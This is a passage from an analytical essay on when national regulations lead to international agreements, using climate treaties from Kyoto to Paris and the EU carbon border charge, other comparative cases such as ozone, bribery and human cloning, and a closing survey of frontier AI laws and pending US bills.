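| Paris Agreement | Submit plans, take measures and report progress | A target with no duty to reach it, until the United States left in 2026 | A target with no duty to reach it |

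### Signing Kyoto without a law at home

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The senators asked President Clinton not to sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set limits for industrial countries unless developing countries accepted new commitments in the same period. Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

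At Kyoto, American negotiators asked for level emissions instead of cuts, a ten-year delay, and some kind of numerical limit for developing countries. The other governments rejected much of this, but the United States still accepted a 7% cut and signed the protocol in 1998. Congress responded by barring the EPA from spending money to carry it out. Vice President Al Gore said the administration would not send the protocol to the Senate without meaningful participation by developing countries, and neither Clinton nor his successor submitted it.

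The Senate had announced in advance what kind of agreement it would ratify (its "win-set", in Putnam's terms), and the president signed one well outside those limits. Richard Benedick, who had led the American ozone negotiators, later wrote that everyone knew in 1997 that the United States "could never join the Protocol as drafted".

In the ozone talks, American firms had expected the EPA to regulate them anyway, so they had something to gain from a treaty. When the Kyoto Protocol was negotiated in 1997, they faced no federal limit on carbon dioxide and no believable threat of one. The threat of limits came from the treaty itself, and the easiest way for firms to avoid the cost was to keep the United States out of it.

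Developing countries had their own reasons for refusing limits. Europe and the United States had produced 55.8% of all greenhouse gases emitted between 1850 and 2002, while China had produced 7.8%. Developing countries also wanted rich countries to show first that they would cut their own emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Many countries had accepted targets that required little beyond the emissions cuts that economic change had already brought. Russia's emissions, for instance, had collapsed along with Soviet industry after 1990. Canada left in 2012, when it was far above its limit. The parties agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia accepted no targets for it, and the amendment that created it took effect only on the last day of that period.

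### The American costs and benefits of Kyoto

Sunstein thinks national costs and benefits explain why the United States led on ozone but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate. His Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under Kyoto | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| United States, making the same cuts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
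| World, under Kyoto | 96 | 217 to 338 | about −120 to −242 |

The EPA had estimated that the United States would gain enormously from protecting the ozone layer, even if it acted alone. But the country stood to lose from acting on climate, whether or not others joined. The estimated benefits were small because the Kyoto Protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The protocol left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required modest cuts from the others.

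The harm from climate change was also expected to fall mostly on countries other than the two largest emitters.

| | Share of world emissions in 2000 | Estimated loss from 2.5°C of warming, as a share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 2.83% |
| Russia | 5.7% | a gain of 0.65% |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |

These estimates fit Europe's support for limits and American reluctance, but they fit India badly, since it had the most to lose and still refused a limit. Poverty and a sense of unfairness probably mattered more to India than the estimated damage.

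Sunstein calls the figures highly speculative, and Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, calls such calculations meaningless. Nobody could estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as a major shift in ocean currents, and much of the possible harm has no market price. Governments also meant Kyoto to be the first of several agreements. If cuts by rich countries would have persuaded poorer ones to accept limits later, the 0.03°C figure leaves out most of the protocol's value.

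Magraw, a government official for most of the period, doubts that any cost-benefit study much influenced American policy. He gives more weight to a Congress hostile to regulation, the political strength of oil and coal, and the two-thirds Senate majority needed to approve a treaty. He reports that when a staff member asked President George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush answered that it "wouldn't be cool".

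Magraw's account of how the decision was made is convincing, but his explanation is closer to Sunstein's than it first appears. Coal and oil companies fought Kyoto because they would have paid for it, and few Americans expected to benefit enough to oppose the companies. People's rough sense of who would gain and lose could have shaped the politics even if nobody had read a study.

Sunstein's remedy is to bring in developing countries and let countries trade emission permits worldwide. By his figures, trading would cut the American cost of Kyoto from $325 billion to $91 billion. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, then the Congressional Budget Office's director and climate policy adviser, doubt that these changes would win over the United States.

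Orszag and Dinan object to what the United States would have to pay to get China to join. Suppose China expects to emit 120 units and receives 120 permits. If it then cuts its emissions to 110, it can sell ten permits to American firms. China would profit at the expense of the United States, where the expected climate damage is as low as before. They also warn that a country with lax monitoring could sell permits for cuts that never happened, which would weaken the whole system.

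Emission cuts can be seen as insurance. The damage estimates treat a small chance of disaster as a modest certain loss, but people often pay more than that to avoid a disaster. This gives a government a good reason to want deeper cuts worldwide, but it does not remove the free-rider problem.

### Copenhagen and the 2009 bill

Governments agreed to decide what would follow Kyoto's first period by December 2009, at a conference in Copenhagen. This time the United States tried to pass a law before the conference. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman-Markey bill. It would have capped most American emissions, aiming to cut them to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, and let companies trade permits under the cap.

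Some large companies supported a national cap. DuPont, General Electric and others had formed a group in 2007 to lobby for one, partly because they expected some kind of regulation and wanted to influence it. Pressure for a level playing field with foreign rivals had already shaped the bill, which would have required importers of certain goods to buy permits from 2020 if the goods came from countries without comparable policies.

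But the Senate had not acted when the Copenhagen conference opened. President Obama could offer only a cut "in the range of 17%", subject to legislation that Congress had yet to pass. The conference ended with a short political accord that the full meeting "took note of" but did not adopt. In February 2010, with the bill stalled, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the companies' group. Senate leaders gave up on a cap that July without holding a vote.

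A national climate law would have made the American offer at Copenhagen more believable, but it probably would not have produced a binding treaty. China and India opposed binding limits on themselves whatever the United States did. The most likely gain was an American policy that later presidents could not have reversed without Congress.

### The places that did legislate

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005 with power stations and factories, long before it covered flights or ships. The EU reduces the total number of permits over time. It gave out too many at first, and in 2007 the price fell almost to zero. After several reforms, the power stations and factories in the system now emit about half as much as in 2005. The EU designed the system largely to meet its Kyoto target, so in this case the treaty helped produce the law.

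Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised this to net zero. The government must set an emissions limit for every five-year period, and an independent committee advises on the limits and reports on progress. The act served as a template for later laws in other countries, including Ireland and New Zealand, though no treaty copied it.

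China opened a national carbon market for power stations in 2021 and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The market started without a cap on total emissions, because companies receive permits according to how much they produce. If the standard is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, a plant that generates 1,000 units gets 800 permits, and one that generates 2,000 gets 1,600. This rewards efficiency but lets emissions grow with the economy. The government plans to introduce fixed caps, starting with some industries in 2027.

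California also acted alone. A 2006 law required the state to return to its 1990 emissions by 2020, about 25% below what it would otherwise have emitted. Sunstein finds the law puzzling, since the cuts were too small to affect the climate and Californians would pay for them. His best explanation is that the state hoped to make clean technology cheaper and encourage others to follow. California met the target early, but Congress did not pass a similar law.

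None of these laws led the largest emitters to accept binding limits. One reason is that fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, whereas a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Carbon limits raise costs for power companies, steelmakers, farmers and drivers, and most of the firms that would lose sales could not expect to profit from the replacements. There was also no cheap replacement at first. When the European system began, solar power cost several times as much as electricity from coal.

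The climate benefits of Europe's emissions cuts gave other governments little reason to match those cuts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so China gains as much from a European cut as it would if it had paid for the cut itself.

The EU gave steelmakers and other firms that faced foreign competition most of their emissions permits free. Power companies had to buy more of theirs, but they sold their electricity mainly within Europe and could pass on the cost. For European industry, free permits were a quicker remedy than limits on foreign rivals, who were exempt under Kyoto. The permits relieved much of the pressure that might otherwise have led firms to lobby for a stricter treaty.

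### How Paris turned national plans into a treaty

After Copenhagen, governments stopped trying to negotiate each country's limit. They agreed in 2013 that each would set its own contribution and announce it before the Paris conference. In November 2014 the United States and China announced theirs together. The United States would cut emissions 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. More than 180 countries had submitted plans by the time the conference ended.

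National policy therefore came before the treaty and supplied most of its content. In this respect Paris resembles the incentive convention on nuclear safety.

American law shaped the wording of the Paris Agreement. On the last day of negotiations, the draft used "shall" in the clause on developed countries setting targets for cutting emissions across their whole economies. American officials objected that this would create a new legal duty and require a Senate vote they would lose. The final text uses "should", and President Obama then joined the agreement on his own authority.

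### Has Paris worked?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) thinks the agreement has played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). In its 2026 report, excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago.

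Growth in greenhouse gas emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, though it attributes part of this to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies.

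The pledges are still much too small to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. UNEP now says the world will certainly pass 1.5°C. Under its most ambitious remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for UNEP's path back to 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |
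| If countries carry out all their pledges | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

By 2035, the pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the necessary cut in emissions. Harlan (2026) reports in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated 2.3°C to 2.5°C. UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions.

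Projected warming under current policies is 2.8°C, the same as last year. It was 3.1°C in 2024, but UNEP says some of the improvement came from changes in its methods. The gap between what governments promise and what their policies would achieve has narrowed, mainly because the promises got weaker.

It is hard to know how much of the slowdown would have happened without Paris. Cheap solar power probably did more than any treaty, and national policies did a lot to make it cheap. From 2000 Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity, which created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, with help from their government, and panel prices fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. Other countries then had a reason to build solar plants whether or not a treaty called for it. This is the affordability route from a national rule to wider adoption, except that it led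 countries to buy panels rather than accept binding limits.

China shows how much national policies can achieve without binding targets. It produces 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but Global Carbon Budget finds that it also accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. China's fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.9% in 2026, while India's will probably rise by 4.4%, faster than India's average for the past decade.

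Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement got nearly every government to adopt a climate plan and report on it. It may also have given domestic supporters of climate policy a deadline and a public promise to point to. It has done much less to limit the largest emitters, because a government can abandon its target without breaking the agreement.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has since tried to reach foreign producers with a carbon border charge, which applies to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity from 1 January 2026. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at the price of European permits, and can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own producers.

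The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they could then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much of its output an industry sells in Europe. Suppose a foreign steelworks makes 100 tonnes of steel, emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, and sells ten tonnes of the steel in Europe. At a carbon price of €80, with the charge fully phased in, it would pay €1,600 on its European sales. If its own government applied the same price to all its emissions, it would pay €16,000. A government would do this only if it had other reasons to want lower emissions.

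If the steelworks sold 90 tonnes in Europe, it would owe €14,400 there anyway, and a national carbon price would add only €1,600. The charge should therefore have the most influence on neighbours that depend on the European market.

The early evidence roughly fits. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and its government openly linked the law to the EU's carbon border charge. Britain, which already had a carbon market, agreed in 2025 to work towards linking it with the EU's, partly so that British exporters could avoid the charge.

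The European charge's effect on China is less clear. The three industries China added to its carbon market in 2025 are all covered by the charge, but China had planned for years to include them, so the charge may have affected only the timing. India has attacked the charge as unfair to developing countries, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

It is too early to measure the full effect of the EU's carbon border charge, because importers will not buy their first certificates until February 2027. So far the charge seems to have encouraged some countries to put a price on carbon, but no large emitter has accepted a binding limit because of it.

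### The American position in late 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement during Donald Trump's first term, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021, and has now left again. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025).

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention, as part of a wider withdrawal from bodies and treaties that he considered contrary to American interests (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Its exit from the convention will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States was the first industrial country to ratify the convention, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that it is the only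 country to have announced it would leave.

The Senate had approved the convention in 1992, so Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. But needing that approval may make it harder to return. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote, and only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement.

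The government is also removing its domestic rules. After the 2009 bill failed, Obama relied on the EPA's existing powers under the Clean Air Act. For vehicles, these powers rested on the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. The agency argues in its *Final Rule* (2026) that the act gives it no authority to set them. In September it repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026).

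States including Massachusetts and California have challenged the withdrawal of the finding in court, and others are contesting the power plant repeal. Both cases were still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* cites UNEP's explanation that electricity demand grew and power companies burned more coal. Global Carbon Budget expects American carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mostly because coal use is dropping back.

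The United States sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. American governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Democrats had just won control of Congress, but *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) predicts that they will have limited power over climate policy while Trump is president.

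## What separates the cases that led to agreements from those that did not

National rules that led to international agreements did so after two to forty years. The comparison below splits ships and aircraft into three rows because the tanker, flight and shipping rules had different results. The entries in the last column are judgments.

| Case | National rule | Years to agreement | Form of agreement | Main route | Trigger event | How much the national rule caused |
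|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | American spray ban, 1978 | 9 | Treaty with binding limits | Level-playing-field pressure | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The ban, little; the threat of a broader rule, a lot |
| Missile exports | American export policy, 1982 | 5 | Non-binding arrangement | Template | Foreign rocket tests, 1978–81 | A lot |
| Nuclear safety | Licensing laws, from 1954 | 32 to the first treaties, 40 to the broad one | Two narrow treaties, then an incentive convention | Template | Chernobyl, 1986 | Most of the content, not the timing |
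| Recombinant DNA | American guidelines, 1976 | No treaty on laboratory safety | None; countries copied the rules | Template | None | Shaped other countries' rules |
| Personal data | Swedish law, 1973 | 8 | Treaty, plus non-binding guidelines | Market-access pressure | None | Much of the content and urgency |
| Tankers | American law, 1990 | 2 | Stricter rules under an existing treaty | Market-access pressure | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | A lot |
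| Flights | European charge, 2008 | 8 | Worldwide offset scheme, weaker than the charge | Market-access pressure | None | Probably necessary |
| Shipping emissions | European charge, 2024 | None yet | None yet | Market-access pressure | None | Little so far |
| Climate | European emissions trading, 2005 | 10 | Treaty without binding targets | Affordability | None | Much of the content, but no binding limits |

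National rules usually mattered more when the agreement came sooner. Part of this pattern comes from how people judge causes, since a longer delay leaves more time for an accident or discovery that could also explain the agreement. All four cases with a trigger event led to an agreement, but so did three of the five without one.

A country's rules can also shape an international agreement that the country never joins. The United States used emissions trading to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the 1990s and pushed for it in the Kyoto talks. According to *Emissions Trading*, the United States then failed to ratify the protocol, while the European Union made emissions trading central to its climate policy.

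### Seven candidate conditions

The cases suggest seven conditions that might favour an agreement:

1. The national rule binds firms and costs them something.
2. Firms can afford to comply, or they have a substitute.
3. A few firms or states control supply.
4. A state with a large market will use it as leverage.
5. The harm crosses borders, and governments recognize it.
6. States can check compliance.
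7. No leading power expects to gain by staying out.

Some of these affect whether an agreement exists at all. Others affect only how strict it is and how well it works.

**A binding, costly rule** helped where the agreement came from pressure, but only when the cost was recurring or still to come and fell on firms with foreign competitors. Sweden's limits on data exports, the American tanker law and the European flight charge all imposed burdens that a common rule could reduce or spread. The CFC spray ban was also binding and costly, but American firms did not ask for an international version because they had already paid to comply. Nuclear licences were expensive too, but power companies had few foreign rivals. This condition helps to explain why governments start serious talks. It matters less for templates, such as the missile rules, which security officials promoted for their own reasons.

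**Affordability** seems to affect how strict an agreement is more than whether one is reached. In 1987 producers had no ready substitute for CFCs in many uses, but governments still agreed to a 50% cut. DeSombre reports that replacing CFCs then cost far less than many had predicted, and governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 1996. They did this through a procedure called adjustment, in which a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits for every party, including those that voted against, without a new round of ratification. Affordability is not enough on its own, since solar panels became cheap and the largest emitters still have no binding limits on their emissions.

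**Concentrated supply** made agreement easier on CFCs and missiles. DeSombre adds that some of the main CFC producers were also the main inventors of the substitutes, which she considers partly luck. Governments also agreed on a treaty on personal data, even though thousands of companies held it. They wanted to regulate how companies used data, not to stop anyone from getting it. Concentration matters most when an agreement is meant to stop others from getting a product. In those cases, it largely determines how well the agreement works. Missile technology still spread under the missile regime because China and North Korea could supply what its members refused to sell.

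**Market leverage** was probably decisive for tankers, and it got governments to negotiate over flights. The nuclear safety convention was agreed without it, although countries joining the EU later had to close reactors that the convention had allowed to stay open. Leverage can also work against an agreement, as American threats over the shipping emissions framework showed, so its effect depends on what the state with the large market wants.

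Recognized **cross-border harm** looks close to necessary for a treaty on safety or the environment. The best evidence is the contrast between Three Mile Island, which led only to voluntary measures, and Chernobyl, which led to two treaties within months. Recombinant DNA also fits this pattern, since an accident would mostly have hurt people near the laboratory and the estimated risk was falling. Cross-border harm does not guarantee binding limits, however, as the climate case shows.

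**The ability to check compliance** mainly affects how strong an agreement is. Governments reached the missile, nuclear and data agreements although none of them provided for international inspectors. Weak checking did harm later, when European firms supplied the Condor II missile program and peer review failed to make Japan's nuclear regulator independent. But none of these agreements required military rivals to give up a weapon on trust, so they are poor evidence of how much checking such rivals would demand.

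**A leading power that gains by staying out** does not always prevent an agreement. European countries made a data treaty without the United States because each could protect its residents' data by refusing to export it. No country can protect itself this way from another's carbon emissions. In climate negotiations, a reluctant power can weaken the terms instead of preventing an agreement. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019) finds that American domestic politics significantly constrained them. Governments had forcefully rejected a system of national pledges in 2009 but adopted one in 2015.

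Ozone and climate, the most popular comparison, differ on almost every condition, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered. The tanker and shipping emissions rules are a more informative pair, because both went through the International Maritime Organization and began with a large market setting conditions for entry to its ports. The main differences were who would bear the costs and whether a major power opposed the measure itself. This makes a leading power's opposition look more important than the leverage of port access, although the two rules also came three decades apart.

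### An older list

In *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands proposed a shorter list and applied it to ozone and global warming, using evidence through 1991. He thought three conditions were necessary: scientific consensus, tolerable economic costs at home, and "global equity" between rich and poor countries. He added four catalysts, including political entrepreneurs and public opinion, that could speed up an agreement but were not necessary.

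His conditions explained why governments had an agreement on ozone by 1991 but not on warming. In 1992, however, they adopted a climate convention, even though many still thought binding cuts were too expensive. They could adopt it because it did not require such cuts. This suggests that high costs limit what a treaty requires more than they prevent governments from signing one.

Equity is missing from the seven conditions and probably belongs there. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and governments later added a fund to help them pay for the change. DeSombre thinks these concessions were needed to bring in states that had done little to cause the problem and had more urgent concerns. Such concessions can also reduce support in rich countries. In the Kyoto talks, a similar exemption for developing countries helped turn the US Senate against the treaty.

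### Testing the list on foreign bribery

Foreign bribery and human cloning did not contribute to the list, so they offer a modest test of it.

| Condition | Foreign bribery, 1977–1997 | Human cloning, 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule binds and costs something | Yes, though prosecutors rarely enforced it | Many bans, but no established industry to lose sales |
| Compliance affordable | Disputed | Yes for cloned babies; disputed for research |
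| Few suppliers | Yes; most large exporters were in OECD countries | Unclear |
| Large market used as leverage | Hardly | No |
| Recognized cross-border harm | Only by the 1990s | Moral objections, but little direct harm abroad |
| Compliance easy to check | No | No |
| No leading power gains by staying out | Not until European politics changed | True of cloned babies, not of research |

From the list, we would have expected an agreement on bribery to come after a long delay and be weakly enforced, which is roughly what happened. The clearest change before the agreement was in recognition of the harm. Brewster writes that in the 1960s many economists and political scientists considered bribery the lesser evil, because it could get business past a rigid bureaucracy. The World Bank treated corruption as a political matter outside its remit until 1996, when its new president called corruption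 a "cancer".

The list is less accurate about cost. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) recounts how American business groups spent the decade after 1977 trying to weaken the bribery law. A task force under President Carter estimated that the law cost the country $1 billion a year in lost trade. In 1981 the Senate approved a bill to soften it, but opponents in the House blocked the bill, and the changes Congress made in 1988 fell far short of what business wanted. Ten years later, almost all the same groups were lobbying for the OECD convention.

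Gutterman attributes the law's survival to the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, after which no politician could openly defend bribery. Brewster doubts that public morality alone could have saved the law. She thinks it survived partly because the Reagan and Bush administrations gave prosecutors few resources to enforce it, which kept the cost to business low. Both explanations may be right. Either way, firms turned to an international agreement after they had failed to weaken the law, not after its costs became severe. The condition should be that a rule is hard to repeal as well as costly.

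Leverage and the ability to check compliance are poor predictors of whether countries will sign a treaty. In trade talks, other governments wanted better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and American negotiators refused to grant it. Compliance was also hard to check because bribes are secret. The exporting countries still signed a binding convention against bribery.

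The two conditions are more useful for explaining how the convention worked. By 2014, well over half the countries in it had never prosecuted a domestic firm or person for foreign bribery. The United States filled some of the gap by prosecuting foreign companies, which by 2017 accounted for seven of the ten largest penalties under the US foreign bribery law. Germany, Switzerland and Britain were also bringing cases regularly by then. Lady (2022), however, argues that the American campaign is bound to fail because it conflicts with other states' national interests. So far, those interests have hindered enforcement more than they hindered agreement on a treaty.

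### Testing it on human cloning

In 1997, the news that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, led to calls for a ban on cloning people. Reproductive cloning means implanting a cloned embryo to produce a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo instead of implanting it.

*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) found that none of the 30 countries it surveyed had laws or guidelines permitting reproductive cloning. The countries disagreed about research cloning. Seventeen did not permit it, while up to 13 might have. The uncertainty was partly accidental, because some laws defined an embryo as the product of fertilization, which cloning does not involve.

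In 2001, at the request of France and Germany, the United Nations began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. France and Germany wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and leave research cloning for later. Spain, the United States and Costa Rica wanted to ban both. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the question for two years, and the General Assembly then shortened the delay to one year.

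The talks ended in March 2005 with a non-binding declaration that asked states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China, India, Japan and South Korea were among those that voted against. According to the meeting record (United Nations, 2005), Britain complained that the assembly had missed the chance for a treaty on reproductive cloning because some states would not accept that others might allow cloning for research.

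As the list suggests, there was little pressure for a treaty. A cloned baby in one country would not injure people in another, no industry wanted rules imposed on its rivals, and nobody threatened to close a market. But the list leaves out the main reason the talks failed. By its criteria, a ban on reproductive cloning should have been easy to agree on once negotiations began, because governments would have given up almost nothing and none of them openly wanted to stay out.

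Differences in the scope of national laws explain much of the failure to agree on a cloning treaty, but the laws were not strictly incompatible. A country that banned both reproductive and research cloning could have joined a treaty banning only reproductive cloning without changing its law. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that some governments feared such a treaty would implicitly endorse research cloning. Countries that wanted to allow research cloning could not accept a ban on both. The ban on reproductive cloning, which everyone supported, therefore could not pass without a decision about research cloning.

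National laws also predicted votes badly. Pattinson and Caulfield's survey found 14 countries with laws that banned both kinds of cloning. Six voted for the declaration, seven voted against it, and Peru was absent. Norway voted against it because it did not want a declaration without consensus. Some of these laws were about to change, as in Sweden, where the government had proposed to allow research cloning explicitly. Even so, a government's own law did not reliably show what it wanted other countries to be free to do.

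European countries had already avoided this problem by leaving a key term undefined in a binding treaty, so that countries with different laws could join. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another but does not define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term covered only people who have been born, which left room for research. By 2017, 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified the protocol.

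Ambiguous wording did not work at the United Nations, where several governments opposed the declaration because others might read it as a total ban on cloning. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organization, reopened the question in 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty, withdrew the recommendation and then made it again. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011 without a decision. Some developing countries without cloning laws wanted a treaty to guide them, while the United States, Germany and Brazil saw no reason to try again. Support for a ban had grown by 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

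The list therefore needs another condition, which is that governments must agree on what a treaty should cover or be willing to leave the disputed part open. Where they disagree, the outcome depends on whether either side can block the part they agree on.

### Why the list is weak evidence

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Historical cases cover only a few of these combinations, so one more case could change the ranking.

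People also study famous successes more than forgotten failures, which can make a condition look important when it is not. Suppose there are 200 costly national rules, and only ten lead to treaties. Eight of the ten concern harm that crosses borders, so cross-border harm seems to matter. But if 152 of the 190 failures also concern such harm, the success rate is 5% with cross-border harm (8 of 160) and 5% without it (2 of 40). Someone who looked only at the ten treaties would miss this.

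A better method is to start with national rules and count how many led to agreements. *Domestic Sources of International Policy* (DeSombre, 2000) does this, so it includes failures, but it covers only one powerful country's environmental rules. No similar count exists for technology rules across many countries, so nobody knows how often those rules lead to agreements.

The conditions also overlap. If a cheap substitute exists, a leading power gains less by staying out. If only a few factories make a product, inspectors can check them more easily. A case that meets three related conditions may therefore offer one piece of evidence rather than three. Knowing that governments signed a treaty about a harm also makes it tempting to decide that they had "recognized" it.

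National rules can also work against an agreement by committing governments to different standards. This happened in the CFC talks of the early 1980s, when the United States and the European Community each defended the kind of rule its own firms could meet cheaply. The tanker rules left a smaller conflict of this kind over hull designs. Negotiators on personal data largely avoided the problem by keeping to principles that national laws already shared.

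## Frontier AI laws: do companies and governments gain from binding their rivals?

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, South Korea and China all have laws that apply to powerful AI models, and the US Congress is considering others. None of these laws has led to an international agreement yet, but they are far enough along to test the conditions that concern the home market: whether a rule is costly, whether firms can afford it, whether a large market can spread it to other countries, and whether negotiators could copy it.

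### What the laws require

Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into making a model, to decide which models to cover.

| Law | Who has the strictest duties | Main duties | When it applies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
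| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the models | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
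| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Identify and reduce risks, monitor incidents | Since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Control content; register and assess services that could sway public opinion | Since August 2023 | Set by other laws |

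In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, New York can fine a large developer for not following the framework it wrote.

The EU act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. In 2026 European lawmakers postponed the rules for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that they did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. The European Parliament expects the whole law to be in effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

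China's rules mostly concern what AI services show the public. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, describes how quickly the early rules became outdated. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its new measures on "generative AI" took effect within nine months.

### The bills in Congress

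By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals for frontier models as of 4 December:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
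- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

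The Republican sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version sets a minimum that states can exceed.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In November, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

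### Reporting is cheap, but delay could be expensive

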